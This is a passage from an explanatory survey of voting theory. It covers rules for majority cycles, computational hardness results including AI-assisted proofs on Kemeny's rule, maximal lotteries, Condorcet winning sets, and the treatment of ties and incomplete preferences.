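Split Cycle avoids choosing between these arguments. In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) say that x defeats y only if x beats y directly, by a margin larger than the strength of every chain leading back from y to x. The smallest majority in any cycle is therefore not a defeat, so defeats cannot form a cycle and at least one option is always undefeated. In the example, a does not defeat b, because a's margin of 1 is not larger than the strength of the chain from b through d to a. But b does not defeat a either, because b does not beat a directly. The Schulze rule does not require a direct win, so it can rank b above a. Holliday and Pacuit doubt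 that anyone could justify this to the supporters of the losing option.

*The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) describes the undefeated options as immune to majority complaints. If a majority prefers y to x, the supporters of x can answer with a chain of majority preferences from x back to y, in which every margin is at least as large as that of y over x. Options in the top cycle can also be defended with a chain, but its margins may be smaller. Ranked pairs, the Schulze rule and the paper's own rule, River, always choose immune options.

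River works like ranked pairs but also skips any majority whose loser has already lost in an accepted majority. In the four-option example, it accepts only a over c, c over d and a over b, so a wins. If d's supporters object that d beats a, the short list makes it easy to reply that a beats c by 11 and c beats d by 9. Nobody can change River's winner by adding an option that every voter ranks below some particular existing option, a form of manipulation that can succeed under ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle.

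Holliday and Pacuit defend choosing both a and b by considering what happens when a new option enters. If b were not running, a, c and d would form a cycle and all five rules would choose a. A majority also prefers a to b, so a's supporters have a complaint if a loses because b entered. But if c were not running, all five rules would choose b, and a majority prefers b to c. Supporters of b therefore have the same complaint about c if only a wins. Only a rule that chooses both a and b avoids both complaints.

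Holliday and Pacuit estimated how often such complaints arise when all rankings are equally likely. With seven options, a complaint arose in more than half of the sampled profiles in which the Schulze rule chose fewer options than Split Cycle. The corresponding figure for ranked pairs was about 85 per cent with six or seven options. Split Cycle avoids these complaints but more often leaves the final decision to a lottery or another vote.

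### A winner that loses every contest

Minimax can choose an option that loses to all the others. Suppose a beats b by 7, b beats c by 11, c beats a by 5, and all three beat d by 1. The worst defeats are 5 for a, 7 for b, 11 for c and 1 for d, so minimax chooses d. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all choose a. Supporters of a can answer its defeat by c by pointing out that a beats b and b beats c, both by larger margins, while supporters of d have no such answer because d beats no other option.

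The political scientist Dan Felsenthal rejected minimax partly for this reason. Darlington (2018) defends the choice of d in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* because d comes closest to being a Condorcet winner. Adding two voters who ranked d first would make it one, while a would need six.

Darlington gives an example in which a village with 605 voters is electing a mayor and must choose a site for a new park. Three candidates each favour a different site and beat one another in a cycle by just over 200 votes. A fourth wants more study of the sites, but holds an unpopular view about the police and loses to each of the others by one vote. The fourth candidate would beat everyone if a single voter moved them from last place to first, while each of the others would need more than 100 voters to change their ballots.

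*Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) adds that if every voter's ranking were reversed, the fourth candidate would win each contest by one vote, while each of the others would still lose one by more than 200. Minimax would therefore still choose the fourth candidate. Critics count this as another fault, but defenders take it to show that the village is almost evenly divided about the fourth candidate, so the narrow defeats are weak evidence against that candidate.

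Darlington also reworks one of Felsenthal's examples, in which 11 voters rank four candidates and d loses to each of the other three by one vote. He places the voters and candidates in a space with three policy dimensions so that each voter ranks closer candidates higher. The average distance from the voters is 42 units for d and at least 77 for every other candidate. This shows that an option can lose every contest and still be the best compromise, although the same rankings would also fit positions that make d a poor compromise.

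Another defence is that a rule that avoids such winners must give up other properties. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) proves that, with up to four options, any rule that meets a certain set of conditions must sometimes choose an option that loses every contest. One condition is that adding a voter who ranks a winning option first never makes it lose. Another is that the rule depends only on the order of the margins by size. Applying minimax only to the options in the top cycle would exclude d, but the resulting rule would break at least one of the conditions.

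The objection is strongest for a group that wants its choice to have an answer to every majority complaint, since d has no answer to any of them. A group that cares more about keeping the largest complaint small has a reason to accept d. Darlington's case for minimax persuaded Andrew Myers to replace the Schulze rule with it as the default on his voting website in 2017.

### Other ways to measure closeness

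"Closest to being a Condorcet winner" can mean several things, and each meaning gives a different rule.

| Rule | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Copeland | Majority results to reverse |
| Minimax | New voters to add, all ranking the option first |
| Young | Existing voters to remove |
| Dodgson | Swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots |

Copeland's rule belongs to class C1 and minimax to C2. Young's and Dodgson's rules belong to C3, because the number of removals or swaps depends on which rankings the voters hold. For instance, the following profile has the same margins as the four-option example.

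| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| a-c-b-d | 10 |
| b-c-d-a | 9 |
| d-b-a-c | 5 |
| a-d-b-c | 4 |
| d-a-c-b | 2 |
| c-d-b-a | 1 |

Option b loses only to a, by 16 votes to 15, so it would become the Condorcet winner if one voter moved it above a. But nobody ranks a immediately above b, so the move takes at least two swaps. A voter with the ranking a-c-b-d, for example, would have to swap b first with c and then with a. Option a loses only to d, by 17 to 14, and needs to rise above d on two ballots. Eleven voters rank d immediately above a, so this also takes two swaps. Options c and d need more, so a and b both win under Dodgson's rule.

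Now add two voters with the opposite rankings a-b-c-d and d-c-b-a. All the margins stay the same, but one swap on the first new ballot puts b above a. Dodgson's rule now chooses b alone, so two voters with opposite rankings do not cancel out under this rule.

Young's rule chooses b in both cases. Removing two voters who prefer a to b makes b the Condorcet winner, while a needs at least four removals to overcome its defeat by d. The margins alone do not always determine which option Young's rule chooses. In the example where d loses to each of three rivals by one vote, if at least two voters rank d last, removing two of them makes d the Condorcet winner. If nobody ranks d last, each removal that helps d against two rivals hurts it against the third, so d needs at least six removals.

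Darlington agrees that the aims of both rules are easy to explain, but he prefers minimax because the winners under those two rules can be hard to compute. He also considers Dodgson's rule especially vulnerable to voters who insincerely rank a strong rival last.

Holliday's 2025 proposal combines two of the measures in the table. It chooses the option with the most wins and, if several tie, the one with the smallest loss. Holliday designed it for political elections with four or five finalists, such as Alaska's, where voters need to understand the rule. In the four-option example, a and b tie for the most wins, and the rule elects b because b loses by 1 and a by 3.

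Four options have only six contests among them, so at least one option loses no more than once, which means the tied leaders never have more than one loss each. With five options, each can win two contests and lose two. In that case, Holliday compares each leader's smallest loss, not its largest, because reversing the smallest loss would be the easiest way to put that option ahead on wins.

For four options with no equal margins, Holliday proved that no other margin-based rule meets a particular set of five conditions. One is that the choice cannot switch from x to y because of a change in the result between two other options. Another excludes any option that loses to a rival if that rival also beats everything the option beats, by at least as large a margin. This rules out minimax, but Holliday considers it the least compelling of the five conditions, since a group might reasonably care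 more about keeping losses small than about wins. Two further conditions single out the rule for five options.

| Rule | Four-option example | a, b and c in a cycle, d losing to all by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | a, b | a, b, c |
| Slater | a | a, b, c |
| Markov set | a | a, b, c |
| Kemeny | a | a |
| Ranked pairs | a | a |
| Split Cycle | a, b | a |
| Schulze | b | a |
| Minimax | b | d |
| Most wins, then smallest loss | b | a |

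### Why some winners are hard to find

To apply Slater's or Kemeny's rule, a group with four options can check every ranking, but with twenty options there are far too many. Better methods exist, but no one has shown that any of them is fast in all cases.

Both rules remove cycles by reversing majorities. Slater's rule reverses as few as possible, while Kemeny's minimises the total margin of those it reverses. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that Kemeny's problem is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, such as testing whether an option belongs to the Banks set. Their proof relies on majority relations with many ties. Tournaments have no ties, which makes such a proof much harder to construct. Whether Slater's problem is NP-hard for tournaments was an open question from 1992 until about 2006, when three separate proofs showed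 that it is.

Researchers then asked whether the problem is still hard when there are few voters. It is easy with two, because each voter's own ranking is optimal under Kemeny's rule. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that it is hard for every even number of voters from four upward, and asked whether it is also hard for three. Bachmeier and colleagues later proved it hard for seven, and therefore for every larger odd number, since adding two voters with opposite rankings does not change which ranking is best. The cases of three and five voters remained open.

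Two independent proofs settled both cases in July 2026. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, starts from Max-Cut, a problem known to be hard, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Peters shows how to turn any network into three voters' rankings whose Kemeny ranking gives the best division.

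Each point of the network becomes six large sets of options, A to F. The majorities between these sets form cycles, which a ranking can break with equally little disagreement by ordering the sets A-B-C-D-E-F or D-A-E-B-F-C. The first order puts the point in the left group and the second puts it in the right group. Each link adds two options. One fits into the ranking with less disagreement if at least one end of the link is in the left group, and the other does so if at least one end is in the right group. Both reductions are possible only when the two ends are in different groups. The ranking that disagrees least with the majorities therefore puts the ends of as many links as possible in different groups.

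The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the construction. It solved the case of five voters after working on its own for nearly seven hours, then the case of three after about four more. Peters had advised it against adapting an earlier construction, and later simplified the proof with help from AI models. A version of the argument has passed the proof checker Lean.

Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, also starts from Max-Cut and proves that the problem is hard even if the three voters split two to one on every pair. All the margins are then 1, so reversing the smallest total margin is the same as reversing the fewest results, and the proof also applies to Slater's rule.

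Finding the winner is harder still, unless some widely believed conjectures are false. Producing a ranking is enough to show that one exists that overrules no more than a given total. Showing that an option wins also requires showing that no ranking with another option on top is better. Madarasi proved that even checking whether a proposed ranking is optimal is hard with three voters.

The difficulty disappears if more than two-thirds of the voters agree on every pair, because no cycle can then occur and the majority relation is itself the best ranking. Madarasi showed that, for any fixed number of voters of three or more, no lower threshold makes the problem easy. Hard cases can arise even when exactly two-thirds of a committee agree on every pair.

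For Slater's rule, fast methods can find a ranking whose number of reversals is within any chosen percentage of the minimum. This may be good enough for summarising opinions, but it is less useful for an election, because a nearly optimal ranking can put the wrong option first.

A computer can quickly apply Copeland's rule, the Markov set, minimax, Schulze and Split Cycle to large numbers of options. Ranked pairs is also quick if no two margins are equal. If some are equal, the winner can depend on the order in which those majorities are considered. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) notes that finding every option that could win under some order is NP-complete.

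## Can a lottery or a small group of options replace the missing winner?

When there is no Condorcet winner, a lottery or a small set of options can be a close substitute. There is always a lottery over the options that no option beats on average. There is also always a set of at most five options such that, for every option outside it, a majority of voters prefer some member of the set, although different voters may prefer different members.

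### A game between two players

Suppose two players each secretly name an option. If one player's option beats the other's, that player scores a point and the other loses one. A player who names a Condorcet winner can never lose a point. In the three-voter cycle, every option loses to another, as a does to c. But a player who picks one of the three at random, with equal chances, breaks even on average, because the pick is equally likely to beat, lose to or match whatever the opponent names.

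John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that in a finite two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees them at least the value of the game on average. Suppose two players each pick an option, and the player whose option the majority prefers wins. The value of this game is zero because both players have the same choices. So for any majority relation there is a lottery that no option beats on average, and therefore no other lottery beats it.

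Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 proposed using such lotteries to make collective decisions. In their version, the player whose option wins scores its margin of victory instead of one point, and the resulting lottery is called a maximal lottery. If we draw one option from it and another from any other lottery, a randomly chosen voter is at least as likely to prefer the first option as the second. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets probability 1, because it would beat any other lottery on average. As *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes, linear programming can find a maximal lottery quickly.

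### Checking two lotteries

In the five-option example with one point per win, the lottery gives a, b and d one third each.

| Opponent names | Draws that beat it | Draws that lose to it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | d | b | 0 |
| b | a | d | 0 |
| c | a, b | d | +1/3 |
| d | b | a | 0 |
| e | a, d | b | +1/3 |

In the four-option example, the maximal lottery computed from the margins chooses a with probability 7/11, b with 3/11 and d with 1/11.

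| Opponent names | Score from a | Score from b | Score from d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 × (−1) | 1 × 3 | 0 |
| b | 7 × 1 | 0 | 1 × (−7) | 0 |
| c | 7 × 11 | 3 × 5 | 1 × (−9) | 83 |
| d | 7 × (−3) | 3 × 7 | 0 | 0 |

Options a, b and d form a cycle, and each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For instance, a gets 7 parts because b beats d by 7. The same formula works for every three-option cycle.

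The lottery's most likely winner can differ from the option other rules choose. In Condorcet's sixty-voter cycle, a beats b by 6, b beats c by 24 and c beats a by 10. The lottery gives a 60 per cent, b 25 per cent and c 15 per cent, although Condorcet's remedy elects b. Option a gets the largest share because only c beats it, and c is risky for an opponent to choose because b beats it so heavily. In the Oakland school election, the formula gives Hutchinson a 66 per cent chance, Manigo 28 per cent and Resnick, who initially took office, 5 per cent.

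### Why a tournament has only one such lottery

Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton (1993) and David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan (1995) proved that the one-point game has exactly one unbeaten lottery in any tournament. A short argument about odd and even numbers shows why.

Suppose there were two such lotteries. Neither can beat the other on average, so they tie. Each does at least as well as every single option, so it must tie with every option that either lottery might draw. For each of those options, let the difference be its probability in the first lottery minus its probability in the second. The differences add up to zero. For each of these options x, the differences for the options x beats have the same total as those for the options that beat x.

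If such numbers exist and are not all zero, then whole numbers with the same properties also exist, and we can keep halving them until at least one is odd. But for each x, the numbers for the other options split into two groups with equal totals, so their sum is even. Since all the numbers add up to zero, x's own number is even too. This holds for every x, which contradicts at least one number being odd.

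The argument also works when all the margins are odd numbers, so the maximal lottery is unique whenever an odd number of voters rank all the options without ties.

Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton defined the bipartisan set as the options that have positive probability in a tournament's unique lottery. In the five-option example it is a, b and d, the same as the minimal covering set. The bipartisan set always has an odd number of members, as *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) shows for any game of this type with a unique solution. It need not overlap with the Banks set, according to *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023). So in some tournaments, a farsighted committee using the amendment procedure could never choose an option that the lottery might draw.

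### Two kinds of consistency

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that, under some technical assumptions, the rule that returns all maximal lotteries is the only one that meets two conditions.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the margins of the two electorates add up. Composition-consistency concerns components, such as several versions of one bill. The probability of choosing some version of the bill should not depend on how many versions there are, and how it is divided among them should depend only on how they compare with one another.

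In the nested tournament with options p, q, r, s and t, the first three form a cycle and act as a single option in a second cycle with s and t. The lottery gives s and t a probability of one third each and splits the remaining third equally among p, q and r. Copeland's rule would elect s for its three wins, but the lottery gives s no extra probability for beating three versions of the same proposal.

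No rule that avoids chance can meet both conditions. Borda's method is population-consistent, but adding similar options can change its winner. Ranked pairs and Split Cycle handle similar options well, but both are Condorcet-consistent. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) cites Young and Levenglick's 1978 proof that no Condorcet-consistent rule that chooses sets of options can be population-consistent.

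Condorcet's 81 voters illustrate the difficulty. They divide into 51 voters for whom b is the Condorcet winner and 30 whose preferences form a perfectly balanced cycle. A fair rule must choose b for the first group and all three options for the second. Population-consistency for sets then requires the rule to choose only b for the combined electorate, because b is the only option it chose for both groups. But a is the Condorcet winner among all 81 voters.

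This conflict does not arise with lotteries, because "b for certain" and "one third each" are different lotteries, so the condition does not restrict the combined electorate's choice. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig suggest that their theorem can be seen as one way to settle the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, since maximal lotteries satisfy a defining property of Borda's method and also choose every Condorcet winner. A supporter of Borda might reply that the condition is easier to satisfy when the outcomes are lotteries. In this example the maximal lottery still elects a, whereas Borda's method elects b.

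### Is it acceptable to decide by chance?

The lottery's guarantee holds only before the draw. If there was no undominated option, a majority will prefer some other option to the one drawn. In the four-option example, d has a 1 in 11 chance of winning, although 20 of the 31 voters prefer c to d and 19 prefer b to d. People who lose an election to d could reasonably feel that their votes should have mattered more than luck.

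Removing d from the draw would not solve the problem. Of the remaining options, a beats both b and c, so the lottery would always choose a, which d beats. The small chance of d makes it worthwhile to give b a chance as well.

The case for a lottery is strongest when the majority cycle is symmetrical, as it is with Ines, Jon and Kay. Nothing in their rankings favours any one option. A casting vote would give one voter extra power, and a fixed order of priority would favour one option, whereas a draw with equal chances treats all voters and options equally. Anyone who rejects the draw has to accept some unequal treatment or leave the decision unmade.

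This reply does not apply to cycles with unequal margins, where ranked pairs or minimax can usually pick a winner without using chance. The case for a lottery then depends on the consistency conditions, and a group could reasonably give those up for a definite answer that it can explain to the losers. Large elections would seldom need a lottery because cycles are rare in them, but small committees with many options would have to draw lots more often.

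### Groups that no outsider can defeat

Another approach is to choose several options. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced Condorcet winning sets in 2011. A group of options is a Condorcet winning set if, for every option outside it, more than half the voters prefer at least one member of the group to that option.

Two options are enough in the three-voter cycle. If the group chooses a and b, only Kay prefers c to both, because Ines prefers a to c and Jon prefers b to c. The other two pairs also work.

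Larger cycles are no harder to resolve with a small group of winners. Charikar, Vetta and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, give an example with six voters who each rank the options in order around the circle a-b-c-d-e-f, starting from a different option. Whichever single option wins, there is another that five of the six voters prefer. But if c and f win together, at most two voters prefer any given outside option to both of them.

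Two options are not always enough. The smallest example, which Christian Geist found by computer, also has six voters and six options. In a slightly modified version, the rankings are:

a-d-b-c-f-e, b-e-c-a-d-f, c-f-a-b-e-d, d-c-f-a-b-e, e-a-d-b-c-f, f-b-e-c-a-d

The pair a and b is not a winning set, because the third, fourth and sixth voters prefer f to both, which leaves no majority against f. Every other pair also lacks a majority against some option. The three options a, b and c do form a winning set, because only one voter prefers d to all three, and the same holds for e and for f.

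### From a growing limit to five

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine showed that the size of the group needed grows very slowly with the number of options. Some option always beats or ties with at least half of the others. If there are no ties, we can put that option in the group, discard everything it beats, and repeat with the rest. Each round at least halves the list, so a group of ten is always enough for a list of a thousand.

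A 2020 result by Zhihao Jiang, Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang implied that 32 options are enough, however long the list is. Charikar and colleagues reduced this to six by changing the two-player game. One player now names a group of options, and the other names a single option and part of the electorate. The second player scores a point for each voter in that part who prefers the single option to every option in the group. The minimax theorem gives a lottery over groups against which every single option does badly. At least one group in the lottery does well by the same measure, and no option that does badly can win a majority against it.

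*A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) then proved that five options are enough, using a market model in which each voter faces personal prices for the options. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a shorter proof without the market.

For any lottery over the options, each voter's ranking can be drawn as a stack of blocks, with the worst option at the bottom and each block as tall as its option's probability. Every stack then has height 1, so in each one a randomly drawn option lies wholly above a cut-off height t with probability at most 1 − t. On average, then, a drawn option lies above the cut-off for at most a share 1 − t of the voters. A fixed-point theorem guarantees a lottery that draws only the options that lie above the cut-off for the most voters. Since these options all have the same share, and no option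 has a larger one, no option lies above the cut-off for more than a share 1 − t of the voters.

If k options are drawn from this lottery, the chance that all of them lie below a given voter's cut-off is at most t^k. There is therefore some group of k options for which all but at most a share t^k of the voters have at least one member at or above their cut-off. If a voter prefers an outside option to the whole group, either the whole group lies below the cut-off in that voter's stack or the outside option lies above it. These two cases cover at most a share 1 − t + t^k of the voters. With five options and t at about 0.67, that share is 46.5 per cent, which is less than half. With four options, the best choice of t gives 52.8 per cent, so the argument narrowly fails.

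The table shows the largest share of voters who might prefer some outside option to every member of the best group.

| Size of group | Worst known elections approach | Limit proved in 2024 | Limit proved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 67.4% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 58.9% | 52.8% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 52.6% | 46.5% |
| 6 | 28.6% | 47.7% | 41.8% |

### Three, four or five?

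Charikar and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that no election is worse than the worst ones already known. If they are right, three options are always enough, but nobody has proved that even four always are. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* lists finding an election that needs four options as an unsolved problem.

Any such election must have at least nine options. In *MILP the Gap*, Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026) used a computer to search for the worst possible mix of rankings for each small number of options. They described the electorate by the share of voters with each ranking, so their result covers electorates of every size.

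De Azevedo and Hennebelle (2026) proved in *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* that four options are enough in the ordinary two-dimensional spatial model. They also showed that three are enough when the voters choose among themselves and measure distance by adding up the differences on the two issues.

*Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (Colinot and Newman, 2026) restates the problem in terms of networks of one-way links. An election that needs four options exists if and only if there is a certain kind of network in which, for every three points, some point has links to all of them. Tournaments of this kind cannot provide one, because they always have two options that between them beat all the others. ChatGPT found the proof of this.

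### When only one option can be chosen

A Condorcet winning set suits a decision that can have several winners, such as choosing nominees for a prize or applicants to interview. Charikar and colleagues suggest that a department could use such a set to draw up a shortlist without half its members pressing for somebody else.

The small group's guarantee depends on letting each voter compare the outside option with whichever member they like best. *Winning in the Limit* (2026) contrasts this with a stricter requirement, that each outside option must lose to some single member of the group. No fixed number of options can always meet that requirement. In some profiles, every group of five faces an outside option against which no member gets much more than 40 per cent of the vote. Song and colleagues also question whether one favourite is enough to justify a large group's choices. If a conference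 accepts 20 papers, a rejected author may not be satisfied to hear that most reviewers preferred at least one of the 20 to their paper.

A group that needs a single option therefore still has to choose within the set, and a majority may then prefer an option outside the set to the one chosen. In the three-voter cycle, two of the three voters prefer at least one of a and b to c. But a beats b in a vote between them, and two of the three voters prefer c to a. The group also has no reason to start with a and b instead of one of the other two pairs.

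A winning set can leave out a Condorcet winner. Suppose Ines ranks three options a-c-b, Jon b-c-a and Kay c-a-b. Option c beats both others, but a and b form a winning set because Ines prefers a to c and Jon prefers b to c. If the group shortlisted that pair, a would win the final vote. Looking for the smallest winning set avoids this mistake, since c forms one on its own. When there is no Condorcet winner, every winning set has at least two members, and the group needs another rule to choose between them.

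## What do ties and incomplete preferences change?

Definitions that are equivalent in a tournament can differ when ties are allowed, so a single solution concept can have several versions. If rankings are incomplete, a tie may mean only that nobody has compared the two options.

### One tie, three answers

Suppose that a beats b, b beats c, and a ties with c. These results contain no cycle, but they don't give a full ranking either. Option a is undominated, but it is not a Condorcet winner because it does not beat c.

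Two well-known extensions of the top cycle give different results for this example. The Smith set keeps the requirement that every member beat every option outside the set. Option a does not beat c, so a set containing a must also contain c. Option c does not beat b, so the set must also contain b. The Smith set is therefore a, b and c.

The Schwartz set requires only that no outside option beats a member. It is the union of all nonempty sets that meet this condition and contain no smaller nonempty set that does. Since nothing beats *a*, the Schwartz set contains only *a*. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets*, prove that the Schwartz set always lies inside the Smith set. If there are no cycles, the Schwartz set consists of all the unbeaten options.

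The Smith and Schwartz sets treat ties differently. An option belongs to the Smith set if a chain of wins or ties leads from it to every other option, so a tie counts in both directions. Option c qualifies because it ties with a, which beats b. Only wins count for the Schwartz set. If a chain of wins leads from y to x, then x belongs only if a chain of wins also leads from x to y. Option c is excluded because a beats b and b beats c, but c has no wins.

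The Schwartz set contains only a, which seems natural because a is the only option without a defeat. Removing b leaves a and c tied, and the Schwartz set then contains both. The choice has changed because an unchosen option was removed, which cannot happen with the Smith set.

The game theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed a third answer, the stable set, in which no member beats another and every outside option loses to some member. Here the only stable set is a and c, because b loses to at least one of them and no majority prefers either a or c to the other. A tournament has a stable set only if it has a Condorcet winner. With ties, there can be several stable sets. If a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, while the other two pairs tie, then a and c form one stable set and b and d form another.

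Counting wins also requires deciding how many points a tie earns. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, d and e, and all other pairs tie. If a tie earns half a point, b comes first with 3 points to a's 2.5, even though a beats b and nothing beats a. If a tie earns more than two-thirds of a point, a comes first.

### Five versions of covering

*Matrix-vector representation of various solution concepts* (Aleskerov and Subochev, 2009) lists five versions of covering for majority relations with ties and compares them on an example with six options.

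| Option | Beats | Ties with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5, 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |

Every option loses to some other option. Options 4, 5 and 6 form a cycle, and no other option beats any of them, so they are the Schwartz set. The Smith set contains all six options. The uncovered set depends on which version of covering is used. For x to cover y, all five versions require x to beat y, and each adds a further condition. The second version is the definition already used for tournaments.

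| Version | Further condition for x to cover y | Uncovered options |
|---|---|---|
| First | x beats or ties with everything that y beats | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Second | x beats everything that y beats | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Third | Everything that beats x also beats y | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Fourth | The second and third conditions both hold | All six |
| Fifth | x beats everything that y beats or ties with | All six |

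Option 2 shows how the differences arise. It loses to 4 and beats only 3, which ties with 4. Under the first version, this tie is enough for 4 to cover 2. The second version requires 4 to beat 3, so 2 remains uncovered. Under the third version, 4 covers 2 because the only option that beats 4, option 6, also beats 2.

More versions result from dropping the requirement that x beat y. Option 4 only ties with 3, but it beats 1, the only option that 3 beats, so without the requirement the second version also removes 3, leaving 2, 4, 5 and 6. Two tied options that beat the same rivals would then cover each other, so the rule must also specify what happens to such pairs.

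Duggan (2013), in *Uncovered sets*, identifies three main definitions of covering in earlier work and adds two more, whose uncovered sets mark the upper and lower limits of the existing ones. A good argument for the fourth version in the table is that, even with ties, it guards against choosing an option that every voter ranks below another, and it excludes no more options than this requires. A group that cares most about a short list might prefer a stricter version.

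### Breaking the ties in every possible way

One general method extends tournament rules to ties without a new definition for each rule. The extended rule chooses every option that the original rule would choose under at least one way of breaking the ties. In the example where a ties with c, breaking the tie for a makes it the Condorcet winner, while breaking it for c creates a cycle of all three options, so the extended top cycle is a, b and c. Brandt and colleagues report in *Tournament Solutions* that this method always turns the top cycle into the Smith set, and turns the uncovered set into the one produced by the fifth version of covering.

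The method preserves the property that a chosen option is never dropped for gaining a win. If a rule with this property chooses x under some way of breaking the ties, it still chooses x after x turns a defeat or tie into a win, because the other ties can be broken as before. The method also preserves composition-consistency and the property that removing unchosen options never changes the choice.

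Extensions designed for a particular rule can lose such properties. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that an extension of the uncovered set need not be composition-consistent, even though the original is. For example, suppose three versions of a bill form a cycle, and each ties with a rival proposal x. Under Peter Fishburn's 1977 definition, x covers an option if everything that beats x also beats that option, even if the two tie. Nothing beats x, so x covers all three versions and is the only option chosen. If the bill had only one version, it would tie with x and the rule would choose both.

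But the general method does not preserve every property, and it can select an option even when every voter prefers another. Suppose Ines ranks three options a-b-c and Jon ranks them c-a-b. Both prefer a to b, while c ties with a and with b. If we break the ties so that b beats c and c beats a, the three options form a cycle, and the extended uncovered set includes b, although neither voter ranks b above a. This happens because the method breaks each tie separately, without checking whether the voters' preferences could justify the combination.

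Some concepts are harder to extend, whatever the method. When every pair ties, every lottery is unbeaten, so there is no longer a unique lottery to define the bipartisan set. Thomas Schwartz proposed six extensions of the tournament equilibrium set, but all six can produce separate minimal retentive sets even with very few options.

### Who counts towards a majority?

Suppose Ines prefers a to b, Jon prefers b to c, and Kay prefers c to a, and none of them has any other preference. Relative majority rule counts only the voters who have a preference between the two options being compared, so a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by one vote to nil, and the majorities form a cycle. Absolute majority rule requires the support of more than half of all voters, which here means two of the three. No option has that much support against any other, so there is no cycle and all three options are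 undominated.

Relative and absolute majority rule agree when everyone ranks all the options without ties. Otherwise, every absolute majority is still a relative majority, but some relative majorities may not be absolute. Requiring an absolute majority can therefore remove cycles but cannot create them. It can also leave more options undominated.

Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein use relative majorities in an example with five voters and six options. Writing ">" for "is preferred to", the voters' preferences are:

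- First voter: e > d > c > b > a
- Second voter: b > a > e, and separately d > c > f
- Third voter: a > c, and separately f > e > d
- Fourth voter: a > c > e, and separately a > b > d
- Fifth voter: e > c > a

These preferences produce seven wins and eight ties. Option e beats d, d beats c, c beats f, and f beats e, but a single voter decides each of the last two contests. No winning side has more than two voters, so no option has an absolute majority over any other. In six of the ties, equal numbers of voters prefer each option. The other two ties, between f and a and between f and b, occur because no voter compares those options.

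### What does a blank mean?

In a hypothetical committee of ten, three members rank c first, a second and b third. The other seven prefer a to b and do not rank c.

| Reading of the seven blanks | Result |
|---|---|
| No view about c, relative majority | c beats a and b by 3 to 0 and is the Condorcet winner |
| No view about c, absolute majority | a beats b; a and c are undominated |
| c ranked last | a beats b by 10 to 0 and c by 7 to 3, and is the Condorcet winner |
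| Position of c unknown | a or c could be the Condorcet winner |

Ranking unmentioned options last is reasonable if voters saw the full list and named those they liked. It makes much less sense when people compare web pages, since nobody has seen most of them. It would penalise pages merely for being little known.

Incomplete preferences also affect rules that compare the sizes of majorities. With complete rankings, ordering majorities by margin gives the same result as ordering them by winning votes, the number of votes on the winning side. When some comparisons are missing, the two orders can differ.

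| Contest | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| b beats c | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| c beats a | 40 | 20 | 20 |

A rule that drops the win with the smallest margin discards b's win over c and chooses c, whereas one that drops the win with the fewest supporters discards a's win over b and chooses b.

Supporters of margins can say that two voters with opposite views should cancel out. Overruling b's win over c disappoints 45 people but pleases 35, while overruling a's win over b disappoints 30 and pleases nobody. Supporters of winning votes can reply that a result with 45 people behind it has more active support than one with 30. The case for margins is strongest if the other voters are indifferent. If their views are simply unknown, either result might change once they answered. (In the Oakland cycle, the two measures disagree about which majority is largest but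 agree about which is smallest, so Hutchinson wins either way.)

A comparison can also be missing because a voter has considered both options and ranks neither above the other. A voter who is indifferent between a library and a swimming pool would prefer the library if its budget rose slightly, while one who finds them incomparable might still be unable to choose. Further questions will not produce a ranking in either case, but a voter who has not yet been asked may have a clear preference. Breaking ties in every possible way therefore lists outcomes that may still happen when preferences are unknown, but assigns voters preferences they do not hold when they are indifferent or find the options incomparable.

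### Winners before all the results are in

A partial tournament is one in which some results are still unknown. *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2012) defines a possible winner as an option that a rule chooses under at least one way of filling in the missing results, and a necessary winner as one that it chooses under all of them. In an unfinished sports league, for example, a team that can still win is a possible winner.

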